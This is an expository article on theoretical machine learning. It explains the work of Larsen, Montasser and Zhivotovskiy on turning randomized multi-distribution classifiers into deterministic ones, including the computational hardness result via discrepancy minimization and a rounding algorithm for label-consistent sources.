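# Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy on Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning

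## One classifier for several data distributions, and why the known learners randomize

Multi-distribution learning is a problem in statistical learning theory, which studies how much data an algorithm needs before its predictions carry over to new cases. The standard problem has one source of data, while this one has several, which may differ a great deal. The algorithm must produce a single classifier whose highest error on any source is nearly as low as possible. The problem comes up when one model must work well for each of several populations, or when institutions that serve different groups of people want to train a model together.

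The best algorithms known for the general case need close to the minimum amount of data, but they output a randomized classifier, meaning a collection of classifiers from which the user draws one at random to make a prediction. In *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (NeurIPS 2024), Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy asked whether a fixed classifier can do the same job. They prove that producing such a classifier is computationally hard in general, and they give an efficient way to convert a randomized classifier into a fixed one when the distributions agree on how inputs relate to labels.

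### The goal

A running example comes from *Collaborative PAC Learning* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2017), which introduced an early version of the problem. Suppose k hospitals with different patients want to use one classifier to predict the same disease. An input x is a patient's record, and the label y is 1 if the patient has the disease and −1 otherwise. Each hospital i has its own probability distribution D_i over pairs (x, y), and these k distributions are the sources. The learner has no direct access to these distributions, but it can draw samples from any hospital it chooses, each consisting of a random patient's record and diagnosis. The error of a classifier f on source i, written er_{D_i}(f), is the probability that f(x) differs from y for a random pair (x, y) from D_i.

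The theory measures the learner's performance against a fixed set of classifiers H, called the hypothesis class. H might contain every rule that compares a weighted sum of test results with a threshold. The VC dimension d measures how flexible H is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that H can label in every possible way, or "shatter". For threshold rules on d − 1 test results, the VC dimension is d.

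Now take each classifier in H and look at the hospital where it does worst. OPT is the smallest worst-hospital error that any single classifier in H achieves. If the best rule in H errs on 4% of patients at its worst hospital, OPT is 0.04. The learner gets two tolerances, an allowed excess error ε and an allowed failure probability δ, and must find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier f with

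max_i er_{D_i}(f) ≤ OPT + ε.  (1)

Theorists call the problem realizable when OPT = 0, meaning that some rule in H is right about every patient from every distribution, and agnostic when OPT may be positive. The classifier f may lie outside H. A learner that outputs such a classifier is improper, while a proper learner must output a member of H.

### How much data the goal requires

With one source, a learner needs about d/ε samples in the realizable case and d/ε² in the agnostic case, ignoring constants and logarithms. The agnostic case needs more samples because a single mistake no longer rules out a classifier. The learner has to distinguish an error rate of 4% from one of 5%, which requires averaging over many patients.

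Collecting that many samples from each of k hospitals multiplies the total by k. A learner that fixes its sample sizes in advance cannot avoid this, because it does not know which hospitals are hard to learn or which are so similar that data from one would do for both. With adaptive sampling, the learner uses its results so far to decide where to sample next, and the total falls from on the order of dk to on the order of d + k. For d = 100 and k = 50, that is a drop from 5,000 to 150, in units of 1/ε or 1/ε².

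The first results were for the realizable case. Blum and colleagues showed that a common classifier can be learned with about ln²(k) times as many samples as a single source requires, provided that k is not much larger than d. A year later, *Tight Bounds for Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights* (Chen, Zhang and Zhou, 2018) and, independently, *Improved Algorithms for Collaborative PAC Learning* (Nguyễn and Zakynthinou, 2018) removed one of the two logarithmic factors. Up to logarithmic factors, (d + k)/ε samples suffice.

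The agnostic case took five more years. In 2022 Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, in *On-Demand Sampling*, settled it for finite classes, with (log|H| + k)/ε² samples and a matching lower bound. For an infinite class of VC dimension d, their method first had to replace H with a finite class, and building that class took samples from every source, which brought back a term dk/ε. In *Open Problem*, Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023) asked the learning theory community to close the remaining gap. They also had an algorithm without the product dk, but its sample bound contained d/ε⁴, which at ε = 0.01 is 10,000 times larger than d/ε².

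Two papers gave answers almost simultaneously at the end of 2023. Peng (2024), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, reached (d + k)/ε² up to a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of k/ε. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, reached it up to logarithmic factors. The two algorithms differ more in computing time than in how much data they need. Zhang and colleagues point out that Peng's algorithm takes exponential time. Their own algorithm accesses H only through an empirical risk minimization (ERM) oracle, a subroutine that returns the classifier in H with the fewest errors on given data, so it is fast whenever that subroutine is.

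Adaptive sampling takes time, because the learner has to wait for each new batch of records. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, studied how the sample size depends on the number of batches, or rounds. In the realizable case, r rounds bring the sample size to roughly d·k^(c/r)/ε, with c between 1 and 2. About log k rounds therefore achieve the optimal sample size, and three rounds already reduce the factor k to √k.

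The lower bound uses hospitals that need different numbers of samples. One needs about d, √k need d/√k each, and the rest need d/k each, but the learner does not know which is which. In three rounds, it can take about d/k samples from every hospital, then about d/√k from each of the √k + 1 that remain, then about d from the last one, for a total of order d. With two rounds, it has to skip a stage and needs about d√k samples.

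The agnostic case is less settled. The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues takes about log(k)/ε² rounds in its plain form. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao modified it to draw samples more lazily. Their version takes about √k rounds, which is fewer than the original when ε is well below k^(−1/4). It is not known whether the number of rounds can be made polylogarithmic in k and 1/ε, but they showed that this would require a substantially different approach from the one these algorithms share.

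### The game, and the mixture that comes out of it

That approach is a game between two players with opposite interests. The learner picks a classifier from H. An adversary picks weights w_1, ..., w_k for the sources, and the learner pays its error on the weighted mixture. In the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues the weights start out equal, and each turn goes as follows:

1. The ERM oracle finds a classifier h_t that nearly minimizes the error on the current mixture of hospitals.
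2. Fresh samples give an estimate r_i of the error of h_t at each hospital i.
3. The adversary multiplies each weight w_i by exp(η·r_i), where η is a small step size, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. This update rule goes by the name of Hedge.

Hospitals where h_t did badly therefore count for more on the next turn. After about log(k/δ)/ε² turns, the algorithm stops and outputs F, the uniform mixture of all the classifiers the learner played.

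The reason F does well takes two steps. Some classifier in H has error at most OPT at every hospital, hence also on every weighted mixture of hospitals, so each h_t has error at most slightly above OPT on the mixture it was up against. Hedge in turn guarantees that the adversary, over the whole game, collects almost as much as it would have by putting all its weight on the single worst hospital from the start. Together these facts bound the average error of h_1, h_2, and so on at every hospital, including the worst:

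max_i E_{f∼F}[er_{D_i}(f)] ≤ OPT + ε.  (2)

Here E_{f∼F} is the average over the draw of f from F. The argument does not bound the error of an individual h_t at an individual hospital. If a hospital has little weight on some turn, that turn's classifier may have a very high error there. The hospital's weight then rises, later classifiers make fewer errors on it, and the average error is still low enough.

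Zhang and colleagues keep the sample size low by reusing data. An earlier version of the game drew new samples for the oracle on every turn. They instead keep one pool of samples for the oracle and add to it only when some hospital's weight has climbed to twice the level the pool was built for. The size of the pool then depends on the highest weight each hospital reaches, summed over all hospitals. That sum could in principle be as large as k, but the hardest part of their proof shows that it stays polylogarithmic.

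### What a single draw loses

If the hospitals draw a new classifier from F for every patient, each hospital's expected error rate is at most OPT + ε, but two patients with identical records may get different diagnoses. A single classifier drawn from F and used everywhere may have an error rate above that bound at one or more hospitals.

Larsen and colleagues work out what (2) still implies. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches m times its average with probability at most 1/m. With m = 2k, the drawn classifier's error at a given hospital reaches 2k(OPT + ε) with probability at most 1/(2k). Adding up this risk over the k hospitals (a union bound) gives at most 1/2. So with probability at least one half the drawn classifier satisfies

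er_{D_i}(f) ≤ 2k(OPT + ε) at every hospital i.

For ten hospitals, OPT = 0.04 and ε = 0.01, the right-hand side equals 1, and every classifier in the world meets that bound.

A small example in the paper shows that even a sharper analysis could not guarantee low error on every source for a single classifier drawn from F. Suppose there are k inputs x_1, ..., x_k, and hospital i sees only patients of type x_i, all of whom have the disease. The classifier h_i answers −1 on x_i and 1 on every other input, and F draws one of h_1, ..., h_k with equal probability. Only one of the k classifiers is wrong at any given hospital, so F has error 1/k on every source. But h_i misdiagnoses every patient at hospital i. With k = 100, F errs on 1% of patients at each hospital, but drawing again does not help, because every classifier in F errs on all the patients at one hospital.

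If H also contains the classifier that always answers 1, then OPT is 0, F still satisfies (2) with ε = 1/k, and every draw from F misses the goal (1) by the largest possible margin for that ε.

Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao state their theorem with the maximum inside the average, as a bound on the expected worst-source error of the drawn classifier. This would be a much stronger guarantee than (2), but the same example contradicts it, because F is an equilibrium of the game up to 1/k and yet every classifier drawn from F has worst-source error 1. An approximate equilibrium does guarantee (2), which is the form Larsen and colleagues use.

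### Why a majority vote suffices only when OPT is zero

A majority vote of all the classifiers easily fixes the problem in the k-hospital example. Only h_i is wrong on x_i, so the vote is correct for every patient when k is at least three. The vote is a fixed function, usually outside H, and one might hope that voting always works.

The majority vote's error on any source is at most twice the average error of the classifiers in F, because whenever the majority is wrong about a pair (x, y), at least half of the classifiers, by weight, are wrong about it too. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao record this bound as a lemma. The factor of two applies to problems with one correct label per input. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) extends the argument to inputs with up to ℓ acceptable labels, where the factor is ℓ + 1.

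In the realizable case a constant factor is harmless. Running the learner with target error ε/2 instead of ε takes about twice as many samples and gives a vote with error at most ε. Blum and colleagues used a variant of this argument in 2017. They learn a number of classifiers proportional to ln(k), such that for each hospital at least 60% of them are good, meaning they have error at most ε/6. Wherever the majority is wrong, at least 50% of all the classifiers are wrong. At most 40% are bad, so at least 10% are good classifiers making a mistake, which is at least a sixth of the good ones. The vote's error is therefore at most six times the average error of the good classifiers, and so at most ε.

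When OPT is positive, the doubling applies to OPT as well, so the vote's error is bounded by 2·OPT + 2ε. More data shrinks only ε. The vote's error can in fact be nearly twice that of F. Suppose that for each of 20% of a hospital's patients, slightly more than half of the classifiers in F are wrong, and that for the other 80% all of them are right. F then errs on just over 10% of patients and the vote on 20%. The bounds of Nguyễn and Zakynthinou for the agnostic case have the same gap. For any small constant α, they guarantee error of at most (2 + α)OPT + ε for a fixed classifier and (1 + α)OPT + ε for a randomized one.

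Larsen and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time rule for combining the classifiers, whether a vote or something more sophisticated, can reach OPT + ε for all sources unless a standard conjecture of complexity theory is false.

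## Proofs of limits: computing time and sample size

Learning a fixed classifier could take more computing time or more data than learning a randomized one. Larsen and colleagues prove computational hardness for every learner, including those that never build a randomized classifier F. The only proof that more data is needed applies to fixed classifiers taken from H, and whether it is needed in general remains open.

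### The theorem on computing time

The proof relies on two classes of problems from complexity theory, NP and BPP. NP contains the yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. BPP contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm using random bits can solve with probability at least 2/3 on every input. Most complexity theorists believe that such algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP, but nobody has proved it.

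Let n = min{d, k, 1/ε}, and let H be any class for which an algorithm can find n shattered inputs in polynomial time. This condition is mild. For example, threshold rules on d − 1 test results shatter a set of d patients, one whose results are all 0 and d − 1 who each have a result of 1 on a different test and 0 on the rest. Suppose that, with probability at least 2/3, a learner for H outputs a deterministic classifier f whose worst-source error is at most OPT + ε, as goal (1) requires.

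If BPP ≠ NP, then either the training time or the time to evaluate f on one input is n^{ω(1)}, meaning that it grows faster than any fixed power of n. The bound includes evaluation time because a learner could otherwise train quickly by storing its data and outputting a program that does the hard computation for each new input.

The result holds even if H has an efficient ERM oracle and the learner knows every source exactly. The difficulty is therefore in choosing the labels, and neither more samples nor a faster oracle would remove it.

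### Balancing the rows of a matrix

Larsen and colleagues show that a fast learner would give a fast algorithm for discrepancy minimization, which is NP-hard. Given an n × n matrix A of zeros and ones, the problem is to choose a sign z_j, either 1 or −1, for each column so as to minimize ‖Az‖_∞, the largest absolute value of any entry of Az. Each entry is the sum of the signs at the positions of the ones in one row, so a small maximum means that the signs nearly cancel in every row. Bansal and Nikolov (2026), in *Discrepancy Theory*, describe the problem as coloring objects red and blue so that each of several given sets is split about evenly.

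Spencer proved in 1985 that every such matrix has signs z for which ‖Az‖_∞ is of order √n, and in 2010 Bansal found a fast algorithm that chooses them. In 2011 Charikar, Newman and Nikolov proved in *Tight Hardness Results for Minimizing Discrepancy* that, for some constant c > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish a matrix with a sign vector z such that Az = 0 from a matrix where every z leaves an entry of Az of size at least c√n. So unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee better than order √n in general, even on matrices that allow a perfect balance.

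Charikar and colleagues start from sets of exactly four elements. Earlier work had shown that it is NP-hard to distinguish two kinds of collections of such sets. In the first, some choice of signs balances every set, giving it two 1s and two −1s. In the second, every choice leaves a constant fraction of the sets unbalanced. An unbalanced set of four has a sum of ±2 or ±4, so the gap is only between 0 and 2. To widen it, they merge the small sets into large ones, using a Hadamard matrix (a square matrix of 1s and −1s whose rows are orthogonal) to decide which to merge. If all the small sets balance, so do the large ones. If a constant fraction do not, orthogonality prevents their sums from cancelling in all the large sets at once, and at least one large set has a sum of order √n. Small sets that overlap would put the same element into a large set twice, so they first sort the small sets into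 a constant number of groups, with no overlapping sets in any group.

### From a matrix to a set of hospitals

Larsen and colleagues' reduction turns the matrix into a learning problem. Column j becomes an input x_j, and the inputs x_1, ..., x_n form a shattered set. Row i becomes two sources, D_i^+ and D_i^−. Both draw uniformly from the inputs whose columns have a one in row i, but D_i^+ labels them all 1 and D_i^− labels them all −1. In the running example, each row is a pair of hospitals with the same patients and opposite diagnoses, so a matrix with n rows gives k = 2n hospitals.

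A deterministic classifier f gives each column a sign, f(x_j). Take a row with m ones, and let s be the row sum, that is, the sum of f(x_j) over those m inputs. Then f answers 1 on (m + s)/2 of them and −1 on the other (m − s)/2. Its error is (m + s)/(2m) at the hospital where everyone has the label −1, and (m − s)/(2m) at the other. The larger of the two is

1/2 + |s|/(2m).

The two errors add up to 1, so no classifier can get below 1/2 at both hospitals.

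H shatters the inputs, so if some z balances every row, H contains a classifier that labels the inputs according to z. Then OPT = 1/2, and the learner has to output an f with worst error at most 1/2 + ε. If every z leaves a row with |s| ≥ c√n, every f has worst error at least 1/2 + c/(2√n), since m is at most n. These ranges do not overlap when ε is below c/(2√n), so one can tell which kind of matrix A is by running the learner, evaluating f on the n inputs and computing its worst error from the formula. This takes polynomial time if the learner and f run in polynomial time.

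The algorithm can simulate the hospitals by using random bits to draw the learner's samples. The theorem assumes BPP ≠ NP, and not just P ≠ NP, because the algorithm uses these random bits and the learner is allowed to fail with probability 1/3.

The reduction also shows why an ERM oracle does not help. On shattered inputs, the classifier with the fewest errors takes the more common label at each input separately, but balancing the rows requires choosing the labels of many inputs together.

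### Two small matrices

Suppose there are four inputs and the rows have their ones at {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4} and {4,1}. If the labels alternate (1, −1, 1, −1), every row contains one input labelled 1 and one labelled −1, so s = 0 for every row. The classifier then has error 1/2 at all eight hospitals, which is the best possible.

With three inputs and the rows {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,3}, any classifier with two possible labels must give two inputs the same label, and those two inputs form a row. For that row |s| = 2 and m = 2, so the worst error is 1/2 + 2/4 = 1. Any fixed classifier therefore misdiagnoses every patient at at least one of the six hospitals.

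Guessing with a fair coin gives error 1/2 at every hospital in both examples. We can build such a guesser F from H by having it choose with equal probability between any labelling of the inputs and its exact opposite. OPT is at least 1/2 for every matrix, so this F meets the randomized goal with ε = 0, and the learner needs no samples. But F gives no information about which labelling would balance the rows, so a procedure that turns F into a good fixed classifier has to find that labelling without help from F.

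Bansal and Nikolov treat the same step as a rounding problem. Each column starts with the value 1/2, the probability that the coin gives the label 1, and each 1/2 is then rounded to 0 or 1 while changing the row totals as little as possible. The smallest achievable change in the worst row is half the discrepancy of the matrix. For a given choice of signs, a row's total changes by |s|/2, and dividing by its m inputs gives the excess error |s|/(2m) from the reduction.

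The learner's task is also easy in the three-input example, where OPT is 1 and so every classifier meets the goal. Finding a balanced labelling when one exists is hard, and a learner that could always do so could also be used to decide whether one exists.

Deciding whether perfect balance is possible is easy when each row of the matrix has two ones. Once one input has a label, every row containing it determines the label of the other input in that row, and so on until all labels are set or two rows conflict. Rows with three ones can never balance, because three signs cannot add up to zero. The problem becomes hard at four ones per row, which is where Charikar and colleagues start.

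### Smaller values of OPT

In all these problems even the best fixed classifier is no better than a coin, which is an odd situation for a hospital. Larsen and colleagues extend the result to smaller values of OPT with a dummy input x_0 that always has the label 1. To bring OPT down to about a target value OPT′, each source returns (x_0, 1) with probability 1 − 2·OPT′ and otherwise draws as before. A classifier that is right about x_0 then has worst error

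2·OPT′ · (1/2 + |s|/(2m)) = OPT′ + OPT′·|s|/m,

with |s|/m taken from the row where it is largest. The gap between the two kinds of matrix is now at least c·OPT′/√n, and it exceeds ε only while n is below (c·OPT′/ε)². As OPT′ falls, the reduction covers smaller and smaller matrices. Once OPT′ is of the same order as ε it covers none of any size, which fits with the success of majority votes when OPT = 0.

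The theorem describes how computing time grows with d, k and 1/ε. If any of these stays bounded, so does n, and the theorem implies nothing about computing time. For the earlier figures of OPT = 0.04 and ε = 0.01, the reduction reaches matrices with at most 16 columns, and a computer can quickly try all 65,536 labellings of 16 inputs. (The constant c in the proof is at most 1, because random signs give row sums whose squares average no more than n.) Bansal's algorithm also limits the result. When the rows have on the order of n ones, it finds a fixed classifier with worst error 1/2 + O(1/√n) in polynomial time, so these problems are hard only if ε is smaller than some constant times 1/√n.

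A slow learner can also succeed. It takes about d/ε² samples from each of the k hospitals, or about dk/ε² in total, and searches H for the classifier whose highest error rate across the hospitals' samples is lowest. With so much data, the error rates in the samples are close to the true ones for all of H at once, so the classifier it finds is within ε of OPT. The search may take exponential time. Larsen and colleagues leave open whether about (d + k)/ε² samples and an ERM oracle would be enough if the rule that combines the oracle's classifiers into a fixed one is allowed to be slow.

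### How much data a fixed classifier needs

If the fixed classifier has to come from H, an algorithm can need on the order of dk/ε² samples, even with unlimited computing time. Zhang and colleagues prove this for every ε below 0.01 and every d of at least 2·log(8k). They construct a class, k sources and a loss function for which any algorithm that finds, with probability above 3/4, a member of H within ε of OPT needs at least dk/(240,000·ε²) samples on average. For d = 100, k = 50 and ε = 0.005, dk/ε² is 200 million, while (d + k)/ε² is 6 million. These figures ignore constants and logarithms. With the factor 1/240,000 included, the proven minimum is only about 830 samples, so the result is informative mainly about how the requirement grows with d and k. The loss function is part of the construction and takes values between −1 and 1, so the theorem as stated concerns general losses, not specifically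 the rate of wrong diagnoses.

The k-hospital example gives some intuition for the product dk. A mixture can include many classifiers that each fail at one hospital, as long as they fail at different ones, but a proper learner has to find a single classifier that fails at none of them. Checking a large class for failures takes a lot of data from every hospital.

Zhang and colleagues have changed how they describe this result. In their abstract for the 2024 Conference on Learning Theory, they called it "the necessity of randomization" and described a barrier "when only deterministic hypotheses are permitted". In the abstract of their August 2025 revision, they call it "the necessity of improper learning" and describe a barrier for "deterministic, proper hypotheses".

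A majority vote is deterministic but usually lies outside the hypothesis class H, so the lower bound does not apply to it. The randomized mixture F is not in H either. F therefore differs from a single classifier in H both in using randomness and in lying outside H, and the theorem does not separate the effects of these differences.

For fixed classifiers that may lie outside H, the known bounds are far apart. At least about (d + k)/ε² samples are necessary, because even learning a randomized classifier takes that many, and the slow learner above needs about dk/ε². No paper published by early December 2026 appears to have settled where in this range the answer lies. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, list multi-distribution learning among the problems "where randomization is needed", but they cite only Zhang and colleagues, whose lower bound is for proper learners,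 and Larsen and colleagues, whose lower bound is on computing time.

### A related task where randomness saves data

Lu, Noarov and Roth prove the kind of result that is missing here, but for a different task, calibrated multiaccuracy. Their predictors output a probability between 0 and 1. Calibration requires that, among patients with a predicted risk of 30%, about 30% have the disease. Multiaccuracy requires that the prediction errors be nearly uncorrelated with every function in a given family of tests G, such as an indicator for patients over 65. Calibrated multiaccuracy requires both, up to an error of ε.

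When the size of G is polynomial in 1/ε, the optimal number of samples is about ε^(−5/2) for randomized predictors and about ε^(−8/3) for deterministic ones, up to logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.01, these rates give 100,000 and roughly 215,000 samples. The ratio between them is ε^(−1/6), which grows slowly as ε shrinks. For larger families, the ratio first rises to about ε^(−1/3), when log|G| is about ε^(−1/2), and then shrinks until the two rates coincide when log|G| reaches about 1/ε. The lower bound for deterministic predictors applies to every fixed function, regardless of computing time.

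The proof of the sample-size limit uses R inputs with known baseline risks, spaced about 1/R apart. The true risk at each input is about ε above or below its baseline, and the learner does not know which. The tests in G force most predictions to lie close to their baselines, so a fixed predictor gives most inputs a value that no other input shares. Calibration must then hold at each of these inputs separately, and the prediction must be on the correct side of the baseline. Finding the correct side takes about 1/ε² samples per input, or R/ε² in total. The argument works for R up to about ε^(−2/3). A randomized predictor does not need this many samples because the tests constrain only its average prediction at each input, while calibration applies to the values it draws, which several inputs can share.

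The argument does not carry over to multi-distribution learning as it stands. It depends on calibration, which groups inputs by their predicted value. A classifier has only two possible outputs, and its error rate does not depend on grouping inputs this way. Also, as Lu and colleagues point out, their task has a single joint distribution of inputs and labels, whereas multi-distribution learning considers the worst case over several.

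In other tasks with a single distribution, deterministic predictors need no extra data. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) proves this for multicalibration, which requires calibration within each group as well as overall. In multi-group learning, one predictor has to do nearly as well on each of many overlapping groups as the best classifier for that group. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) shows that a deterministic predictor for this task needs no more samples than a randomized one, up to logarithmic factors, if a computer can put the inputs in order.

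A lower bound on sample size would be hard to derive from the failure of rounding alone, as an example in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) illustrates. Patient a is healthy, patient b is ill, and both are equally common. A randomized predictor assigns a risk of 1/3 to a with probability 2/3, and a risk of 2/3 otherwise. For b, the probabilities are swapped. This predictor is perfectly calibrated because one third of the patients assigned 1/3 are ill, as are two thirds of those assigned 2/3. Every fixed predictor restricted to these two values has a calibration error of at least 1/6, but the fixed predictor that assigns 0 to a and 1 to b is perfect. A lower bound on sample size for multi-distribution learning would likewise have to cover fixed classifiers that no rounding of F can produce.

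## Algorithms that turn a randomized classifier into a fixed one

The hard problems in the reduction all contain pairs of hospitals with the same patients and opposite diagnoses. Larsen and colleagues show that when the sources do not conflict in this way, an efficient algorithm can convert any randomized classifier into a fixed one using little extra data.

### Sources that agree on the labels

Let D_i(y | x) denote the probability that an input x has label y at source i. The sources are label-consistent if D_i(y | x) = D_j(y | x) for every input x, every label y and all sources i and j. In the running example, this means that patients with identical records have the same chance of having the disease at every hospital. The hospitals may still differ in how common each record is, for example if one treats mostly children and another mostly pensioners.

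In a simple special case, a rule f* determines the label of every record at every hospital. The rule may lie outside H, so OPT may still be positive. This does not make learning much easier. Larsen and colleagues cite a 2014 result by Ben-David and Urner that, for a single source, learning with deterministic labels requires almost as many samples as the general agnostic case.

Their positive theorem assumes label-consistent sources and a finite number of possible inputs. Take any randomized learner that reaches goal (2) with m(ε, δ) samples. Their Algorithm 1 uses this learner as a subroutine and outputs, with probability at least 1 − δ, a fixed classifier with worst-source error at most OPT + ε. It needs

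m(ε/2, δ/2) + O(k·ln²(k/(εδ))/ε²)

samples. With the learner of Zhang and colleagues, the total is (d + k)/ε² up to logarithmic factors, which even a randomized classifier requires. The conversion also runs in polynomial time if the ERM oracle does.

### The conversion step by step

The basic tool is rounding. For each possible record, the algorithm draws one classifier from F and gives that classifier's answer to every patient with that record. The draws for different records are independent. At each hospital, the expected error of the resulting classifier equals the error of F, but the actual error may be far from its expectation.

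Suppose each record determines the diagnosis and F is wrong about each record with probability 5%. At a hospital with 10,000 equally common records, the rounded classifier misdiagnoses 5% of patients, give or take about 0.2 percentage points. At a hospital where all patients have the same record, it has a 95% chance of misdiagnosing none of them and a 5% chance of misdiagnosing all of them.

Algorithm 1 therefore treats common records separately:

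1. Run the randomized learner with tolerances ε/2 and δ/2 to obtain F.
2. Draw on the order of ln²(γ)/ε² samples from each hospital, where γ is a constant multiple of k/(εδ). For each record that appears n times in a hospital's sample, subtract the number of −1 labels from the number of 1 labels and divide by n. If the result is further from zero than a threshold of order √(ln(γ)/n), fix the majority label for that record.
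3. For every other record, draw a classifier from F independently and fix its answer.

The threshold in step 2 guards against majorities that arise by chance. For k = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a record must appear at least eight times to pass the test, even if all its labels agree.

In the earlier example with k classifiers, where each hospital has a single type of patient and F errs on 1/k of the patients at every hospital, rounding alone usually fails. It gets all k types right with probability (1 − 1/k)^k, which is about 37% for k = 100. Otherwise it misdiagnoses every patient at one or more hospitals. Algorithm 1 does no rounding here. Every sample from hospital i is x_i with label 1, so step 2 fixes the label 1 for x_i, and the final classifier makes no errors.

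### Why the fixed classifier does nearly as well as F

Let β_x be the probability that input x has label 1, minus 1/2. If β_x = 0.1, a patient with record x has the disease with probability 60%. Under label consistency, β_x is the same at every hospital. A classifier that gives x its more likely label errs on x with probability 1/2 − |β_x|, and choosing the other label raises this to 1/2 + |β_x|. If D_i(x) is the share of hospital i's patients who have record x, the random choice of label for x can therefore change the hospital's error by 2|β_x|·D_i(x).

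Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far a sum of independent random quantities strays from its mean. If each quantity lies in an interval of length c_x, the sum exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most exp(−2t²/Σ c_x²). With c_x = 2|β_x|·D_i(x) and t = ε/2, the probability that rounding adds more than ε/2 to the error at hospital i is at most

exp(−ε² / (8·Σ_x β_x²·D_i(x)²)),

where the sum runs over the records that step 3 rounds.

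Larsen and colleagues call a record heavily biased if

β_x²·D_i(x) > ε²/(8·ln(4k/δ))

for at least one hospital i, and lightly biased otherwise. If step 3 rounds only lightly biased records, each term β_x²·D_i(x)² is at most D_i(x) times this threshold. The shares D_i(x) add up to at most 1, so the whole sum is at most the threshold. The probability above is then at most exp(−ln(4k/δ)) = δ/(4k), and a union bound over the k hospitals gives δ/4.

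For ε = 0.1, k = 10 and δ = 0.05, the threshold is about 0.00019. A record whose label is certain (β_x = ±1/2) is heavily biased if it accounts for more than about 0.075% of the patients at some hospital. A record with β_x = 0.1 has to account for more than about 1.9%. A record whose patients have the disease with probability 51% is never heavily biased, even if every patient at a hospital has that record, because the choice of label changes the error by only two percentage points.

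Rounding works without step 2 when no single input has much probability. Two 2026 papers on learning from partly corrupted data use this fact. In *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, Blanc (2026) shows that rounding adds an error of order √(p·ln(1/δ)) if no input has probability above p. In *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*, Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026) make one random choice for each of many small regions when the inputs follow, for instance, a Gaussian distribution.

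Larsen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ/4, step 2 fixes a label for every heavily biased record and every label it fixes is the likelier one. Telling a bias of β_x from zero takes about 1/β_x² observations. A heavily biased record appears often enough in the samples from some hospital because, by definition, its share there is at least order ε²/β_x², up to a logarithmic factor. Step 2 may also fix labels for some lightly biased records, which does no harm.

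On the records from step 2, the fixed classifier gives the more likely label, so no classifier, including F, has a lower error there at any hospital. On the records from step 3, its error exceeds that of F by at most ε/2. Since the error of F is at most OPT + ε/2 at every hospital, the fixed classifier's total error is at most OPT + ε at every hospital. The probabilities of failure, δ/2 for the learner and δ/4 for each of the other steps, add up to δ.

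### Where the proof needs the sources to agree

Step 2 uses samples from one hospital to fix a label for all hospitals. If most patients with some record are ill at one hospital and healthy at another, any fixed label is wrong for most of them at one of the two. Step 3 works even if β_x differs between hospitals, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to each hospital separately. The proof therefore works as long as the hospitals agree on which label is likelier for each record, which is a weaker condition than full label consistency.

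The hard problems from the previous section violate even this weaker condition, and they do so on heavily biased records. Every label in these problems is certain and every record in a row has a share D_i(x) of at least 1/n, so β_x²·D_i(x) is at least 1/(4n). The reduction takes ε below c/(2√n), so the threshold for heavy bias is below 1/(32n). If Algorithm 1 samples D_1^+ first, it labels every record in row 1 with 1 and then errs on every patient from D_1^−.

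### Storing the classifier

Step 3 makes a random choice for every possible record. With 100 yes-or-no test results there are about 10^30 records, far too many for a table. Larsen and colleagues replace the table with a hash function, a formula that computes a random-looking number from each record. They number the records, pick a prime p larger than the number of records, and draw r random coefficients for the polynomial

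q(x) = α_0 + α_1·x + ... + α_{r−1}·x^{r−1} (mod p).

The values of q at any r different records are independent and uniformly distributed over 0, ..., p − 1. To classify a patient with record x, the program computes the probability that a classifier drawn from F answers 1 on x, and answers 1 if q(x)/p is below that probability. The coefficients never change after training, so the same record always gets the same answer.

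Setting r = 2·ln(4k/δ) is enough, which gives 14 coefficients for k = 10 and δ = 0.05. With 100 tests, they take up about 1,400 bits. Hoeffding's inequality requires full independence, so the proof uses a similar but weaker bound for r-wise independent quantities. To compensate, Larsen and colleagues lower the threshold for heavy bias by another logarithmic factor, and the number of extra samples grows from order k·ln²(k/(εδ))/ε² to order k·ln³(k/(εδ))/ε².

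The fixed classifier is slower to use than the randomized one because it has to run every classifier in F to compute the probability of the answer 1, while the randomized one runs only a single classifier drawn from F.

For infinite input spaces, Larsen and colleagues give only initial ideas. If F is finite, they divide the inputs into finitely many groups so that each classifier in F gives all inputs in a group the same label. The VC dimension limits the number of groups. They believe that treating each group like a single input should be enough, but they do not prove it. One difficulty is that hospitals that agree about every record may still disagree about the majority label of a group containing both healthy and ill patients, because how common each record is varies between hospitals.

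### Fixed predictors of probabilities

Noarov and Roth solve a related problem in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, for predictors that output a risk between 0 and 1. Let Y be 1 if the patient is ill and 0 otherwise, and let G be a family of groups, with g(x) = 1 for members of group g and 0 for everyone else. The multicalibration error of a predictor h is

max_{g∈G} Σ_v |E[g(X)·1{h(X) = v}·(v − Y)]|,

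where v runs over the values that h outputs and 1{h(X) = v} is 1 if the patient's predicted risk is v. Each term compares the predicted risk v with what happened to the members of the group who received that prediction, weighted by how common they are.

When the number of groups is polynomial in 1/ε, a randomized predictor with error at most ε needs about ε^(−3) samples, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier methods for deterministic predictors needed about ε^(−6). Noarov and Roth reduce this to ε^(−3), matching the randomized rate. At ε = 0.1, the number of samples falls from a million to a thousand, ignoring constants and logarithms.

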